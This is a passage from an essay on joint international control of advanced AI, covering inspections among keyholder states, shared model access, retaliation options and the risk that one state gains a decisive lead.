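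Keyholders would need permanent inspectors in one another's laboratories, with the right to report their findings in full to the other keyholders. A keyholder in the lead would resist this, as Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence shows, because details that prove a lead can also help others catch up. Sharing those details would partly help joint control by narrowing the gap, but it could also spread dangerous methods.

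Shared access would help lagging keyholders keep up. Aarne and Petrie describe putting copies of the leading model on other states' protected chips, where those states could use it privately and the leader couldn't take it back. That is better than access over the internet, which the leader could cut off in a crisis. But a leader with ten times as many chips could still do far more with the same model, and it might not share its newest one. The other states could distil the model they were given, but they would still be working from an older one.

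Finally, the others must be willing and able to retaliate. Their threat to resume their own AI race is believable because they would want to race once the leader had defected. A threat to cut off chip supplies is believable if they can bear the resulting losses. Aarne and Petrie also suggest licences that would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing, mainly to give lagging states leverage to make the leader slow down or share. Bombing data centres would be more drastic and might start the war the agreement was supposed to prevent.

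### After a decisive lead

None of these protections would be enough once one keyholder's lead became decisive. The other keyholders might detect a violation within an hour and have no way to stop it. Their keys might still be secure, but the leader would no longer need the shared model those keys controlled, because its newest model would be far better. The leader could rely on the chips it had until it could make its own, and it could prevent or survive retaliation.

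If one keyholder gains a decisive lead, the others can't stop it, almost by definition. The disagreement is about how easily a lead in AI becomes decisive. Turning better AI into military power may require huge numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build and are hard to hide. A nuclear-armed submarine could still deter a state with much better software. But Aarne and Petrie warn that superior strategy, hacking or persuasion might bring a military advantage without any new weapons.

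The leader could therefore be far ahead but still vulnerable for a long time. Its rivals could probably protect their territory during that period, but would find it much harder to insist on a say in how the leader used its AI. They would have little to threaten the leader with short of nuclear war, and few people would believe that threat in a dispute over, say, what AI tutors teach.

The best time to agree on joint control is before anyone is far ahead. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a state with a 55% chance of winning values the race at 0.74 and would gain from an equal agreement worth 1. At a 75% chance, it values the race at 1.01 and would want better terms. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, so keyholders who wait for clear proof that one of them is pulling ahead will probably wait too long.
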